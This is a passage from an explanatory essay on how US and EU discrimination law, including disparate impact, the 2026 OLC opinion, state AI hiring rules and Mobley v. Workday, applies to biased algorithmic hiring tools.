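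An example from Zuiderveen Borgesius shows how the justification test might apply to a model. A company trains software to find good employees and defines them as people who are rarely late. People with an immigrant background are on average poorer, live further from work and are delayed more often, so the software gives them lower scores even if they do the job better. Punctuality is a legitimate aim. Using it as the label might be appropriate for bus drivers, whose passengers are waiting, but would be hard to justify as necessary for programmers who can start when they like.

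The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, reached a similar position in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007). Czech schools had used psychological tests to place children in special schools with a simpler curriculum. By the applicants' figures, a Roma child in the city of Ostrava was 27 times as likely as another child to be placed in one. The court found indirect discrimination without requiring proof that the authorities intended it. It also doubted that the tests were suitable for Roma children, so giving every child the same tests was not in itself a defence.

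Like most discrimination statutes, the EU directives protect only listed characteristics. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a model can sort people into new groups that match none of these characteristics. Such statutes would not apply to that sorting, but it might still be unfair, for instance if it reinforced social inequality.

### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory. In December 2025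 the Justice Department also rescinded parts of its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* on 9 June 2026. The opinion holds that the EEOC's guidelines violate both Title VII and the Constitution because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. It argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers protect themselves by making decisions based on race.

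Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that throwing them out was illegal differential treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a claim.

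The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intent. Employers would only have to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would be presumed job-related. Applicants would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists. The warehouse could probably keep its recommendation rule on this reading, since referrals are a cheap and plausible way to find reliable workers.

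Critics dispute the opinion's description of the law. The National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, replies that Title VII forbids unjustified practices and has never made a statistical gap illegal by itself. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue in an essay that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works. The essay's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

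The critics have the stronger argument on this point. The guidelines don't impose liability for effects alone, since an employer can keep a test that produces a gap if a study shows that the test is valid. The opinion's objection to the burden of such studies is more convincing, because the guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for one type of study. An employer who can't afford the study may well prefer to adjust its selections to close the gap.

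*Griggs* also poses a problem for the opinion, because the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power even though it accepted that nobody had proved intent. The opinion answers that the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts suggest that Duke Power might have lost even under the narrower reading, but the Court's stated reason was that good intentions do not excuse a harmful and unnecessary requirement.

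The opinion repeals nothing and, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes, binds only the EEOC. Private claims and claims under state law survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), so job applicants can still sue over disparate impact, but they can expect little help from federal agencies. *Ricci* left open whether the doctrine is compatible with equal protection, and the opinion gives employers an argument to use in court.

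### What the states did

Several states moved the other way. California's civil rights regulator issued rules, in force since October 2025, that apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools and make an employer's bias testing relevant to its defence. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 for employment, housing and other fields. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. The zip code provision would cover the warehouse's postcode column.

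In an executive order of December 2025, the federal government also objected that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results, and it told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The objection assumes that the uncorrected results are true. If a model was trained on the former manager's decisions, correcting its results could make them more accurate.

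### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American test of these questions is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, who sued in 2023, is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 on and that every employer rejected him, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He also alleges that the software relies on biased training data. His résumé listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so it could reveal his race and approximate age without stating either.

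In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Workday argued that it only supplies software and that the discrimination laws cover employers. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in July 2024. The laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one. If Workday's customers let its software reject applicants, as Mobley alleges, they have given it a job that employers traditionally do, and Workday can be liable as their agent whether it uses a person or a program to do that job.

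Lin tested the argument by imagining a vendor selling employers a tool that, without their knowledge, screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers would have no intent to discriminate, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be held liable as their agent. But she rejected another of Mobley's theories, that Workday is an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers.

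In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin held that Mobley had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. His claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability went ahead, so the case is now about effects. In 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join, and in December it approved a plan for notifying them (Charap and Houri, 2025).

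On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled on a further motion to dismiss. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report that she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools in the state, even though some applicants live elsewhere. She also allowed one plaintiff to argue that software can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it, so the ruling does not settle whether the claim had merit.

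Workday then failed to get an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to a July entry in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Lin had ruled that they can, but Workday argued that two federal appeals courts have held otherwise, HR Dive reports. The June opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel expressly does not address age claims, so a court that adopted its reasoning would not have to end the largest part of the case.

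None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminated. On a motion to dismiss, judges assume the allegations are true and decide only whether they state a plausible claim. To win, the plaintiffs will need evidence of how the tools scored different groups, and they may not be able to get all of it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its own bias tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results.

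### When the correction is itself differential treatment

An employer who finds a disparate impact may break the law by removing it. Suppose a hiring model passes applicants who score above 60, which lets through half of the white applicants and 30% of the Asian ones. Lowering the cut-off to 52 for Asian applicants alone might equalise the shares. But the 1991 Act that wrote disparate impact into Title VII also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex. A white applicant who scored 55 could complain that an Asian applicant with the same score got an interview.

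The two applicants' cases are less symmetrical under the philosophical accounts than under American law. A lower cut-off meant to undo the former manager's refusals involves no ill will and is hard to describe as demeaning to white applicants. It may still harm the white applicant who scored 55, and anyone applying a harm account has to weigh his loss against the gain to an applicant the firm would otherwise have rejected. If the Asian applicants' scores understate their ability, he may also have been the weaker candidate.

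Employers take less legal risk when they change the model for everyone. The warehouse could stop using postcodes, or train the model on how well workers did the job instead of on the former manager's choices. *Ricci* itself allows employers to consider how to design a fair test before they give it. New Haven's mistake was to discard the results after people had taken the test.

The Office of Legal Counsel casts doubt even on this, because it regards a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. Yet it also expects applicants to propose alternatives with less disparate impact, and an employer can't judge such a proposal without comparing results by race. A firm that replaces a label because it measures the wrong thing has a good answer to the objection about purpose, and a stronger one than a firm that tries 20 equally accurate models and keeps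 the one with the smallest racial gap. Bloomberg Government reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for bias.

European law has the same conflict but leaves more room for corrections. The Race Equality Directive lets countries allow measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. The EU's Court of Justice has set limits in cases about sex. In 1995 it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically promoted a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women were under-represented. Two years later it accepted a similar German rule that allowed exceptions when an individual man's circumstances favoured him. A model that added fixed points for every woman would be more like the first rule than the second.
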